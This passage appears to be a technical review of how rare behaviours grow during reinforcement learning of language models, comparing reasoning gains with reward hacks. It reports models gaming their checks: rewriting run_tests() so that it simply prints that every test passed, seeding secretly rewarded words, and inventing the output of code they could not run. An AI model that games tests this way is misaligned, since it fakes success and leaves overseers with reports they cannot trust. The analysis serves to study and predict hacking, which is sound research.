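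The starting rates may account for the rest. All six published rates are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%. If the true rate was 0.045%, the same calculation gives about 100 steps. The rates for "ocean" and "copper", which perhaps appeared three times and twice, would also have to be overestimates, which is possible but makes this explanation less likely. With one run per word and such uncertain starting rates, the experiment can rule out a logistic law only if the measured rates are accurate, and it can't establish which law is right.

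Rad and colleagues compare sampling a limited number of rollouts to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations around the smooth curve are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts in a group. Two runs with the same starting rate can therefore diverge early, when a few lucky or unlucky samples provide most of the training signal.

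Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that rarer hacks are amplified more slowly, but that none is too rare to be amplified. The data support this down to a starting rate of 0.16%. At a starting rate of one in a million, a word would appear about once in 7,800 steps of 128 stories, which is far longer than many training runs. The normalised-advantage law, with the rate in the table, would put the word's onset at about step 3,000, before the model was likely to have written it even once. For behaviours this rare, the smooth equations no longer apply, and whether there is any growth depends on the number of rollouts.

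### When the reward varies most

A second set of runs followed the variation in reward within each group. The model now had to write short texts that obeyed rules such as using no commas, and the hidden word was "silver". The training reward combined both:

reward = (1 − w) × score for following the rules + w × 1 if "silver" appears

In this experiment, Prime Intellect distinguishes three phases. At first, "silver" is almost absent and the hidden reward hardly varies, so there is almost no signal to learn from. The word then spreads from near zero to about half of the answers in roughly 20 steps, and the variance of the reward rises steeply. Once "silver" stays above one half, the variance falls back towards zero because nearly every answer contains the word. In every run where hacking took off, the variance peaked within two steps of the halfway point, when "silver" appeared in 34% to 58%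 of answers.

The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that earn it. This is largest when p is one half, so the peak has to fall there, at least approximately. The finding confirms that the measurements work as expected, but the peak comes too late to be an early warning, because half of the answers already hack by then. The rise before the peak is more useful, since the variance is already at 19% of its maximum when a behaviour is in 5% of answers. However, anyone monitoring it would have to know which part of the reward to watch, and a genuine solution that becomes common produces the same rise and fall. In the "silver" runs, the difficulty of the visible task also changed how soon the word began to spread quickly, which no equation for a single behaviour can capture.

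### Discovery and sharpening in a trillion-parameter model

For reasoning, no experiment has planted one habit at several starting rates in this way. The closest large-scale evidence shows how success rates change over a long run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to base models with 104 billion and a trillion parameters, and tracked pass@1 and pass@1024 on mathematics problems during early training. Pass@1024 rose at first, then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper calls the first phase "discovery", in which the model unlocks dormant ways of reasoning, and the second "sharpening", in which it learns to use them reliably.

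A single growth curve could produce both phases. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. Raising the success rate to one in 500 lifts that chance to 87%. At a success rate of 0.3%, the chance is 95%, so pass@1024 is close to its maximum while pass@1 is still near zero. The early rise in pass@1024 could therefore be the amplification of very rare solutions, and the later rise in pass@1 could be the same process further along. In that case, "discovery" would not mean that the model found anything new. Success rates for individual problems would help to test this, because a model that had learned new methods should start solving problems it had previously failed in far more than 1,024 attempts.

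The phases do not always occur in this order, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) predicts nearly the reverse. In its toy model, training first reinforces common answers that are not the best, which narrows the range of outputs. Rare but better answers become more common only later, if training continues long enough. The rewards may explain the difference. In the toy model, some common answers receive a reward without being the best, whereas a final-answer check gives wrong solutions no reward, so common mistakes in Ring-Zero were less likely to be reinforced.

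Tang and colleagues also compared four training algorithms on the 104-billion-parameter model, with the same data and learning rate. The results are directly relevant to how rare behaviours grow. Under the ordinary clipping rule, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has changed by more than a certain ratio. A rare token reaches that limit after a tiny absolute change, since going from 0.1% to 0.13% is already a 30% increase. Two of the algorithms, DAPO and CISPO, were designed to let rare tokens gain more. CISPO limits a token's weight but never removes the token from the update.

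CISPO and DAPO were much faster than GRPO at reducing the number of groups in which every rollout failed. Their rewards also grew faster, but they were more prone to collapse. CISPO was the fastest of the three and the most likely to collapse. The fourth algorithm, GSPO, kept the model's outputs varied but did little to encourage the longer answers that the researchers wanted early in training.

This is a reason to think clipping may make a difference in practice. Rad and colleagues' calculation assumes small updates, but Tang and colleagues made about 16 updates from each batch, and by the last one the model could have changed appreciably since it wrote the answers. Part of the instability also arose because the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same token, and boosting rare tokens magnified the difference.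 After the researchers corrected for this difference and kept a penalty for moving away from a reference model, training remained stable.

Another way to boost rare successes is to change how the advantage is calculated. The later Prime Intellect documentation lists MaxRL, an algorithm that divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. In the two-option model the average reward is p, so the log-odds grow at a rate of η(1 − p), which is highest when the behaviour is rarest. The plateau then lengthens only with ln(1/p₀), much as under natural gradient. None of these methods restricts the boost to honest solutions, so they should also shorten the plateau before a rare hack, though Tang and colleagues did not test this.

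### Many prompts and many behaviours

In the two-option model, one number controls one behaviour, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning on one prompt changes its answers to others. This sharing helps a trick spread when it works on every problem, as on LeetCode, but it can also create plateaus unrelated to the starting rate when prompts call for different behaviour.

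Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked this out for the smallest possible case, with two situations and two actions. The right action differs between the situations, but one shared parameter shifts the preference for an action in both. If the model succeeds in the first situation with probability J₁ and in the second with probability J₂, then

dJ₁/dt = 2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) × J₂(1 − J₂)

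and the same holds with the two exchanged. The first term is the plain-gradient law, and the second is the interference. Suppose the success rates are 30% and 5%. The first then grows, but the second shrinks, because the interference is about twice as large as its own growth term. Only when the first situation is nearly mastered, and its influence fades, does the second begin to recover, from an even lower rate than before. Overall performance shows a rise, a plateau and another rise. With eight situations, the networks in Schaul and colleagues' simulations went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

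These plateaus come from interference combined with reinforcement learning's dependence on the model's own samples. When Schaul and colleagues gave the same model the correct actions as training examples, the plateaus disappeared. In supervised training the push on the log-odds is 1 − p instead of p(1 − p), so a rare behaviour gets the strongest push. This fits the Countdown experiments, in which a little fine-tuning on examples was enough to get both backtracking and a hack past the stage where reinforcement learning is slowest. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* draws a similar contrast in its theory. Worked solutions give feedback on every step, so they can teach a model long chains that it cannot begin to learn from an outcome reward.

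Prime Intellect's word experiment suggests that rewarding one behaviour can change many others. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the rates of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model had started to write a different sort of story, less like a fairy tale, in which a weekday could plausibly occur. "Copper" needed no such change, since a forest story can easily include a copper key, and rewarding it barely affected other words. The need for a different sort of story may be another reason the model was slow to learn "Tuesday", one that the word's starting rate does not reflect.

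Reasoning is also harder to fit to this model because it is more than one behaviour. A problem may have several correct methods that earn the same reward, and these compete. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under plain policy gradient, the more common of two equally rewarded options always pulls further ahead. Suppose one method starts at 2% of answers and another at 1%, and everything else fails. By the time the two together make up half of the answers, the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 6:1. Under natural gradient it would stay at 2:1. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all pattern for GRPO. The share of correct answers can therefore follow a smooth curve while most of the methods that produce them disappear.

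The starting rate can decide what the model ends up learning. With two options and an accurate reward, training always makes the better one dominant eventually. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that this fails when an answer requires several choices in a row. In one example, the model gets full reward if it picks the correct operation at every step, but consistently picking the opposite one also leads to the right result half the time. If the base model favours the correct operation strongly enough, training makes it dominant. Otherwise, a correct choice at one step brings no clear advantage, because the model will probably choose wrongly at the others, and training reinforces the opposite operation instead.

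An inferior chain that reaches the right answer half the time is close to a hack, because it earns reward without doing the intended task. In this example, the same equation, reward and model can produce either the reasoning gain or the shortcut, depending only on the base model's initial preference.

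## Whether the growing behaviour is the one that earns the reward

The growth equations link a behaviour directly to its reward, but in practice training rewards whole answers. A behaviour can therefore grow because it causes the reward, or because it appears in the same answers as something else that does.

When a model passes with a wrong program by overwriting the tests, the hack causes the reward, because the program would have failed the original tests. Reflection doesn't necessarily cause the reward that follows it. If an answer contains "wait" and ends correctly, the model may have corrected a mistake after that word, or it may be that it would have reached the right answer anyway.

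### How a harmless word gets reinforced

Suppose a share b of the answers to a prompt contain some behaviour. These answers pass the check at a rate of p₁, and the others pass at a rate of p₀. In the two-option model with a plain advantage, the average push on the behaviour's log-odds is

b(1 − b)(p₁ − p₀)

If a hack always passes and everything else fails, p₁ − p₀ is 1, which gives the push calculated earlier. The formula contains only the difference in pass rates, so training responds the same way whether or not the behaviour caused that difference.

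Suppose half of a model's answers are careful and pass 60% of the time, while the other half are hasty and pass 40%. The word "wait" appears in 30% of the careful answers and 10% of the hasty ones, but has no effect on whether an answer passes. Answers with "wait" then pass 55% of the time and answers without it about 49%, so training reinforces the word. Once nearly all answers are careful, those with and without the word pass at about the same rate, so its frequency should level off at roughly 30%, whereas a behaviour that earned the reward itself would keep spreading.

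GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so p₁ and p₀ have to be measured on the same prompt. If a model reflects mostly on hard problems, its reflective answers will have low accuracy overall, even if reflection helps on every one of those problems.

### Whether reflective answers are more accurate

Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight answers, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection, question by question. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. That is close to what one would expect if reflection made no difference, although a count of questions doesn't show how large the gains and losses were. The test also covers only the finished model, and they point out that reflection may have helped the model explore during training.

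In a much larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed models through training. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, and the smallest Qwen model also on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They sampled answers every 50 steps, more than a million in total, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model changed strategy partway through. It did so in about 6.3% of answers, and these shifts did not become more frequent with training.

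On mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 14.4% of answers with a shift right, compared with 32.7% of answers without one. The overall figures, 2.6% and 16.4%, are misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. Part of the mathematics gap also reflects the difficulty of the problems. At the sampling temperature used in training, the raw gap was about 12 percentage points, and a regression that compared answers to the same problem reduced it to about 6.

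The 6-point figure is the relevant one for GRPO. It means p₁ − p₀ was about −0.06, so a correctness reward would have pushed shifts down slightly, about a sixteenth as strongly as an always-successful hack of the same frequency would be pushed up. This fits the finding that shifts did not become more common.

These runs are less informative about sudden reasoning gains, because the models hardly improved. The small Qwen model went from 31% to 35% on mathematics in 950 steps, and Llama 3.1-8B gained the most, about 8 points. The definition of a shift is also strict, requiring an explicit cue and a real change of plan, so it excludes routine checking of a calculation. Even in DeepSeek-R1, the full reasoning model released alongside R1-Zero, the judge found shifts in no more than 5% of mathematics answers.

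Reconsidering helped when the researchers prompted it. They asked each problem twice, adding an instruction to reconsider the second time, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation of a second pass. Still, the result suggests that the models could benefit from reconsidering but did not do so unprompted at the right moments.

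### Planting "Wait" and then training

Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait", after which the model used the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. They predicted that reinforcement learning would then make the word more frequent. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not appear once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

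The obvious objection is that training may have selected for short answers and lost the word as a side effect. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers ran into the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned nothing, and the average answer shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. Kou and colleagues checked this in several ways:

| Test | "Wait" per thousand tokens before RL | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
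| Main run, all answers | 7.52 | 0 |
| Main run, finished answers only | 6.91 | 0 |
| 64 solutions instead of 512 | 1.60 | below 0.01 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens, finished answers only | 7.45 | below 0.01 |

In the run with the longer limit, accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 68.2%, and about a fifth of answers remained too long at the end. Length therefore doesn't explain the loss. Kou and colleagues conclude that training penalised the marker itself.

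In another control, the planted word was the neutral "Next", and reinforcement learning cut its use by about 88%. Some of the loss of "Wait" may therefore come from the model dropping an artificial style that fine-tuning had given it, whatever the word, although "Wait" disappeared far more thoroughly than "Next". With the longer limit, the model seeded with "Next" reached 66.6% accuracy, almost as high as the model seeded with "Wait", so the gain did not depend on having been seeded with "Wait".

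*Countdown-Code* used much the same procedure for a hack and found the opposite result. Reinforcement learning made the hack dominant in two models. The tasks and models differ, but one would expect this contrast if the hack caused reward and the word did not.

A reflective habit can help a model learn even if the word associated with it contributes nothing, so the experiment does not show that such habits are useless. In the solutions used for fine-tuning, "Wait" may rarely have introduced a real correction. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama to check its work and backtrack, those habits did help it learn.

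### Whether "wait" signals an error

The best evidence that "wait" can serve a purpose comes from OLMo-3, whose base model already used the word often. Kou and colleagues copied the opening steps of a solution and inserted one arithmetic mistake into the copy. They had each checkpoint continue both versions and recorded whether a revision word appeared within two sentences.

Counting only the cases where "wait" follows a mistake would not be enough, because a model that wrote it after every sentence would score perfectly. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to distinguish two situations from the readiness to respond. Let H be the share of faulty openings followed by the word (hits) and F the share of correct openings followed by it (false alarms). The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are

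d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the word is equally common after correct and faulty steps. A lower c means the model writes the word more readily in both cases.

| "Wait" in OLMo-3 | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| After a mistake (H) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
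| After correct steps (F) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

If the model had only become more likely to write "wait", without getting better at detecting errors, its hit rate would have been about 54% at the observed false-alarm rate of 25.4%. The actual hit rate was 73.7%, so "wait" had become a better signal of errors. Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would lose its connection with errors as it spread. The main change was that the model missed fewer mistakes. A single "wait" became only slightly more informative. If half of the openings contain a mistake, 70% of the base model's uses follow one, compared with 74% after training.

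There are also signs that actual revision increased. In a small blind audit of OLMo-3's answers, human experts judged that 1.3% of the base model's sentences contained a revision, compared with 15.9% late in training. The sample was only 60 sentences, and the late-training figure could be anywhere between about 4% and 36%. One of the two language models that judged the same sentences reported a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. This disagreement is a reason for caution about studies that rely on a single AI judge, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's main analysis does.

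None of this shows that "wait" earned the reward. Noticing an error helps only if the model then fixes it, and the test did not measure whether the final answers were right. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing such words reduced accuracy only slightly in models trained with reinforcement learning. The result may also depend on how the model was trained. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, sensitivity changed little, rising from 0.82 to 1.02 in a 7-billion-parameter model and falling from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter one.

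Evidence on whether written reasoning as a whole affects the answer is also mixed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding final answers can make the written reasoning matter less to the answer. But on the hardest level of a standard mathematics set, the paper's measure of causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The paper suggests that the model depends more on good intermediate steps when tasks are harder.

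### Longer answers from the way losses are averaged

Longer answers are another common sign of improved reasoning, but answers can also grow for reasons unrelated to correctness. Tang and colleagues compared two ways of combining the training signal from an answer's tokens in their 104-billion-parameter model. The first gives every token equal weight, so a long answer counts for more in total. The second divides the total by the answer's length. Answers grew much longer with the first method and stayed the same length with the second.

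Tang and colleagues also found that answers grew longer on questions the model already got right at the first attempt. A question gives no training signal when every rollout passes, so at least some of this growth probably came from training on other questions. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely raised the reward.

In another run, the format reward checked only the tags around the reasoning, and the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. Tang and colleagues describe this as exploiting the loose format, but the reward stayed flat while the answers grew, so this was not reward hacking in the usual sense. The garbled text stopped when the researchers also required each answer to end properly.

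Liu and colleagues attribute growing length to the opposite method, dividing each answer's loss by its length. Each token in a failed 4,000-token answer then gets a quarter of the penalty given to each token in a failed 1,000-token answer, so long failures persist. When the researchers removed this division, along with division by the standard deviation of the rewards, answers stopped growing out of control and wrong answers became much shorter.

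Both groups may be right about their own runs. Without division by length, long successes get a larger total reward but long failures also get a larger total penalty, so the net effect on length should depend on whether long answers succeed more often. In either case, a choice about averaging changed the length of answers while the standard for correctness stayed the same. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in Open-Reasoner-Zero's published code. Open-Reasoner-Zero's "step moment" was partly a jump in length, so averaging may account for some of it.

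### Better accuracy from random rewards

Even accuracy can rise without a reward for correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several kinds of reward. The model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems started at 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 percentage points when correct answers were rewarded, by 24.1 when selected wrong answers were rewarded, and by 21.4 when a virtual coin toss decided each reward.

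They traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program as part of its solution and predicts the output without being able to run it. Before training, 65% of its answers used code reasoning. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, while the others were right at most 35% of the time. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers using code reasoning to as much as 95.6%.

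Reasoning in code helps this model. When Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code reasoning is only part of the explanation, because the model improved just as much on the standard problems when they rewarded wrong answers only if those answers contained no Python.

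Code reasoning grew under random rewards, even though neither it nor anything that accompanied it affected the reward. Researchers disagree about why. Shao and colleagues point to the clipping rule, which lets common tokens gain more probability per update than rare ones and so could favour what the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, the consistent gain disappeared, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

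Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too small to guide learning. They find that clipping makes outputs more predictable but does not by itself make them more accurate. In their account, random rewards harm an accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers to reward by accident. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found little or no benefit outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) adds that Llama gained from uninformative rewards on two kinds of logic task while almost never using code.

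A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributed it to contamination. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the standard test problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

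Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that contamination cannot fully explain the gains, because they also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the average gain was 0.6 points for that checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. So the effect depends on the model being trained as well as on which answers happen to get a reward.

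The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The best-run figures need careful interpretation, because picking a run by its accuracy brings back information about correctness that random rewards don't provide. The averages don't have this problem, and they are much smaller.

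These results call for more caution in interpreting reasoning curves than hacking curves. If clipping is the cause, it favours behaviours that are already common, such as code reasoning at 65%. It would not make a hack that starts at 0.09% dominant, and under random rewards that hack would earn no more than any other behaviour.

### Which jump to compare with the onset of a hack

A jump in reflective words and a jump in accuracy can each happen without the other. Accuracy rose steeply in 17 zero-RL models that rarely wrote "wait", and in the experiment where training erased the planted word. Changing the length limit or how losses are averaged can also allow more reflective words without making the model better at solving problems.

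Only the jump in accuracy can fairly be compared with the onset of a hack, and only under certain conditions. A solution that passes an accurate check causes its reward, just as a working hack does, so it is natural to compare the share of rollouts that solve the task with the share that successfully hack it. The jump on the factory-programming task HAS is the clearest example of such a reasoning gain, because the pass rate itself jumped and the task uses an invented language, which rules out contamination.

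Accuracy on standard benchmarks is less reliable for comparison. The test problems may have appeared in the training data, and accuracy also depends on answering in the expected format. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of the standard test problems without a prompt template and none with the template used for R1-Zero. Training with that template could therefore produce a large rise in accuracy while the model mostly recovered an ability it already had. A parallel run with random rewards would help show how much of a gain depends on rewarding correct answers.

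The same caution applies to the words that accompany hacking, because most early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment did not mention cheating. Counting mentions of it would have dated the onset of hacking too late. A reflective habit such as backtracking could be compared with a hack if researchers first showed experimentally that it raises the pass rate on the same problem. They could suppress or induce backtracking at successive checkpoints, as Shao and colleagues did with Python before training, and measure the change in correct answers.

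## How solving and hacking compete within one run

When a problem has both an honest solution and a loophole, a single training run can show how reinforcement learning affects solving and hacking. The model, the algorithm and often the reward are the same for both, so any difference in how they spread must come from the behaviours themselves. In such runs, how fast one behaviour spreads depends on how often the other earns reward.

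### Hacking that fails, fades and returns

Wu and Tang's runs with a writable run_tests() went through three phases. The first was the early burst of failed rewrites, which lasted about 10 steps. From about step 10 to step 25, the model rewrote the tests less often and mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success because they were medium and hard. After about step 25, it went back to rewriting the tests, and now the rewrites passed. Both Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B showed this pattern, with five random seeds each.

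The early rewrites contained real checks, and writing those correctly takes some of the same skill as solving the problem. In one answer from step 5, Phi-4-mini was writing a program to decide whether two strings are one edit apart. Its own test required the program to answer no for "abc" and "abdc". Inserting a "d" turns the first into the second, so a correct program would have failed this test. By step 100, the rewritten tests just printed that everything had passed, which takes almost no problem-solving skill.

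The rebound therefore occurs because one kind of rewrite fades and another replaces it, so a curve that counts both as hacking dips in between. The first kind could fade only when honest attempts outscored it. A failed rewrite still earned 0.5 for code that compiled, the same as a failed honest attempt, so honest attempts scored higher only in groups where some of them passed.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase led the model to the better hack by teaching it what a passing output looks like. That is possible, but there is a simpler explanation. The model had produced about 6,400 answers by step 25, and a few print-only rewrites among them could have been enough for the hack to start spreading. Sampling the untrained model for such rewrites would show whether it needed the honest phase to find them.

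### What holds the hack back

Wu and Tang thought the model returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. They first tested this with easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did.

The second test is more informative because easy problems differ from hard ones in more than the reward they supply. The researchers capped how many correct answers, out of the 256 answers at each step, could contribute to the update. They set the cap at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, the honest phase was shorter and successful hacking began sooner when the cap was lower. Because the cap changes neither the problems nor the reward for hacking, this is good evidence that reinforcing honest solutions delays hacking.

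Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a larger test of problem difficulty in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used the same loophole and three training sets of equal size. Before training, Qwen3-4B could solve 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems in these sets. They counted a run as hacking once its hacks outnumbered its correct answers. All ten runs on the hardest set hacked, compared with six out of ten on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. The difference in the number of hacking runs could be chance, but the delay was statistically clear. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, which suggests that the honest runs were not just slow to start hacking. They also tried to supply more honest reward by making the reward denser, but this gave no clear result.

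*Countdown-Code* reports that hacking emerged as performance on the real puzzle stalled or fell, and concludes that hacking displaces reasoning. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because an answer there counts as a hack only if it passes without solving the puzzle. When 80% of answers are hacks, at most 20% can be solutions, whatever the cause.

### How a rare hack can overtake a common solution

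In the LeetCode runs, hacking prevailed over solving, which is puzzling because solving earned the same reward and started out over 200 times as common. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the hard problems and tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers.

On a single problem, it should have lost. Let c be the share of correct answers and h the share of successful hacks. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Adding a third option to the earlier two-option model gives, for plain policy gradient,

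d ln(h/c)/dt = η(1 − c − h)(h − c)

The hack gains on the solution only if the hack is already more common. If the solution starts at 20% and the hack at 0.09%, the hack shrinks to about 0.02% by the time the solution reaches 99%. Rad and colleagues found the same winner-take-all pattern for GRPO.

Now suppose there are M equally hard problems. One parameter controls the hack on all of them, because the same trick works everywhere, while each solution has a parameter of its own. The equation becomes

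d ln(h/c)/dt = η(1 − c − h)(h − c/M)

The hack now gains on honest solving once its rate exceeds the solving rate divided by the number of problems. Deng and colleagues used 992 problems in their version of the task, so the threshold is about 0.02%. A hack rate of 0.09% is well above that. At 16 problems per step, any one problem comes up about once every 62 steps, while the hack can earn reward on every problem at every step.

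The calculation exaggerates the contrast, because honest skills, such as handling empty inputs, also carry over to many problems. If solving carried over as completely as the hack, the first equation would apply again and the hack would lose. The outcome therefore depends on how much more widely the hack transfers, which nobody has measured directly. The equation also predicts that easier problems slow the hack down, both because c is larger and because fewer answers go unrewarded. But for a set with a 49% solving rate, the threshold would still be only about 0.05%, so the equation does not explain why four of the easy runs stayed honest.

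Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that doesn't depend on such a simple arrangement of parameters. Let q be the share of hacks among the answers that the check accepts. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. The hacked share grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

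The second term, called "hack bias", is never negative. For given directions it increases with q, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. In the one-problem example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so hacks must make up more than half of the accepted answers before their share grows. With M problems, leakage shrinks to −1/M while hack bias stays close to q, so a much smaller share is enough.

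If we swap the labels in the condition for hacks to crowd out correct answers, we get the condition for correct answers to crowd out hacks, so the theory supports a shared rule of growth. The theory also shows how this rule can favour one over the other, because the directions depend on what the model has to learn for each.

A loophole that works on only one problem should spread poorly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides a rough test of this. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has only about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of the exercises for 400 steps, with five seeds. Some wrong programs earned reward from the start, but the share that did so did not grow. It also stayed flat in a second model family, fell in a third, and did not grow in a run twice as long. On new exercises,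 the model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than one trained with much more thorough tests.

The equations predict this for errors that don't carry over, at least where correct programs are more common than wrong ones. But it is not a clean test of transfer, because the wrong programs read like honest attempts with bugs and differ from test rewriting in kind as well as in how widely they apply. The models were also small, and larger ones might find patterns in the weak tests.

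### When the hack is an extra

Rewriting the tests is a substitute for solving the problem. In Prime Intellect's "silver" runs, the hack was an extra, since a text could follow all the visible rules and also contain the secretly rewarded word. The company kept the word fixed and varied how hard the visible task was:

| Visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of texts hacked |
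|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass a single easy check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one of the checks | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| All checks, averaged | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven checks, averaged | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, somewhat more slowly when the model had already mastered the task, and slowest when the model could still improve at it. The table appears to show one run per row, so the smaller differences may be noise. The difference between the last two rows is also hard to explain, since the model could still improve at both tasks.

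Prime Intellect explains the pattern by "competing gradients", meaning that each update carries little information and the parts of the reward compete for it. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards would create such competition. Suppose "silver" adds 0.2 to the reward of one answer in a group of eight. If all eight have the same visible score, that answer has an advantage of 2.65. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, its advantage averages about 1.5. However, the company's default advantage calculation omits this division, so the competition may have another cause.

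In another run, the company added a visible rule against words containing the letter "v". Using "silver" now broke a rule, but the company reports that adding the rule encouraged the hack. It attributes this to the large number of words containing a "v", which made the visible reward harder to raise and left the hidden word as the easier source of reward.

Easy problems delayed hacking on LeetCode but not here, probably because the LeetCode hack replaced solving the problem, while this one earns a bonus on top of solving it. A model that already solves a problem every time gains nothing by rewriting the tests, because all its answers already earn full reward. With a bonus, once the model has mastered the visible task, only the bonus still makes some answers score higher than others. Easier training problems should therefore protect against hacks that replace honest work, but not against hacks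 that add to it.

Some hacks earn reward without a correct answer, but a model can still solve the problem while using them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers and gave full reward to any answer that was correct or contained a trigger word. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and mostly still did the arithmetic properly, so accuracy rose but levelled off below its usual maximum. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

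To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. They measured how common each trigger was before training and whether answers containing it scored higher or lower than the others on an accurate check. Common triggers led to collapse if they were associated with worse answers and to a plateau if they were associated with better ones. Rare triggers spread if they were associated with better answers. Those associated with worse answers became even rarer, although every answer containing them earned full reward.

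That last result is surprising because a behaviour that always earns reward should become more common. The model probably wrote these phrases so rarely that ordinary learning moved it away from the style they belonged to before the reward for using them had much effect. In Moya and colleagues' terms, leakage was negative and outweighed hack bias.

In the runs that had levelled off, using the accurate check at every tenth step restored most of the lost accuracy. The trigger usually stayed, and the model learned to combine it with correct working. In the runs where the trigger had caused a collapse, the accurate check prevented the collapse only if the researchers used it at every second step. So rewards from an accurate check do not always eliminate a hack. If an answer can contain both the hack and correct working, training can make both common.

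### SimHack

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that predicts, before training starts, when hacking will take over. It replaces the language model with a table of each training problem's probabilities for three outcomes: correct, hacking and other. The starting values come from the untrained model's answers. At each simulated step, SimHack selects problems in the training recipe's order, samples outcomes from those probabilities, converts the outcomes' rewards into advantages, and updates the table.

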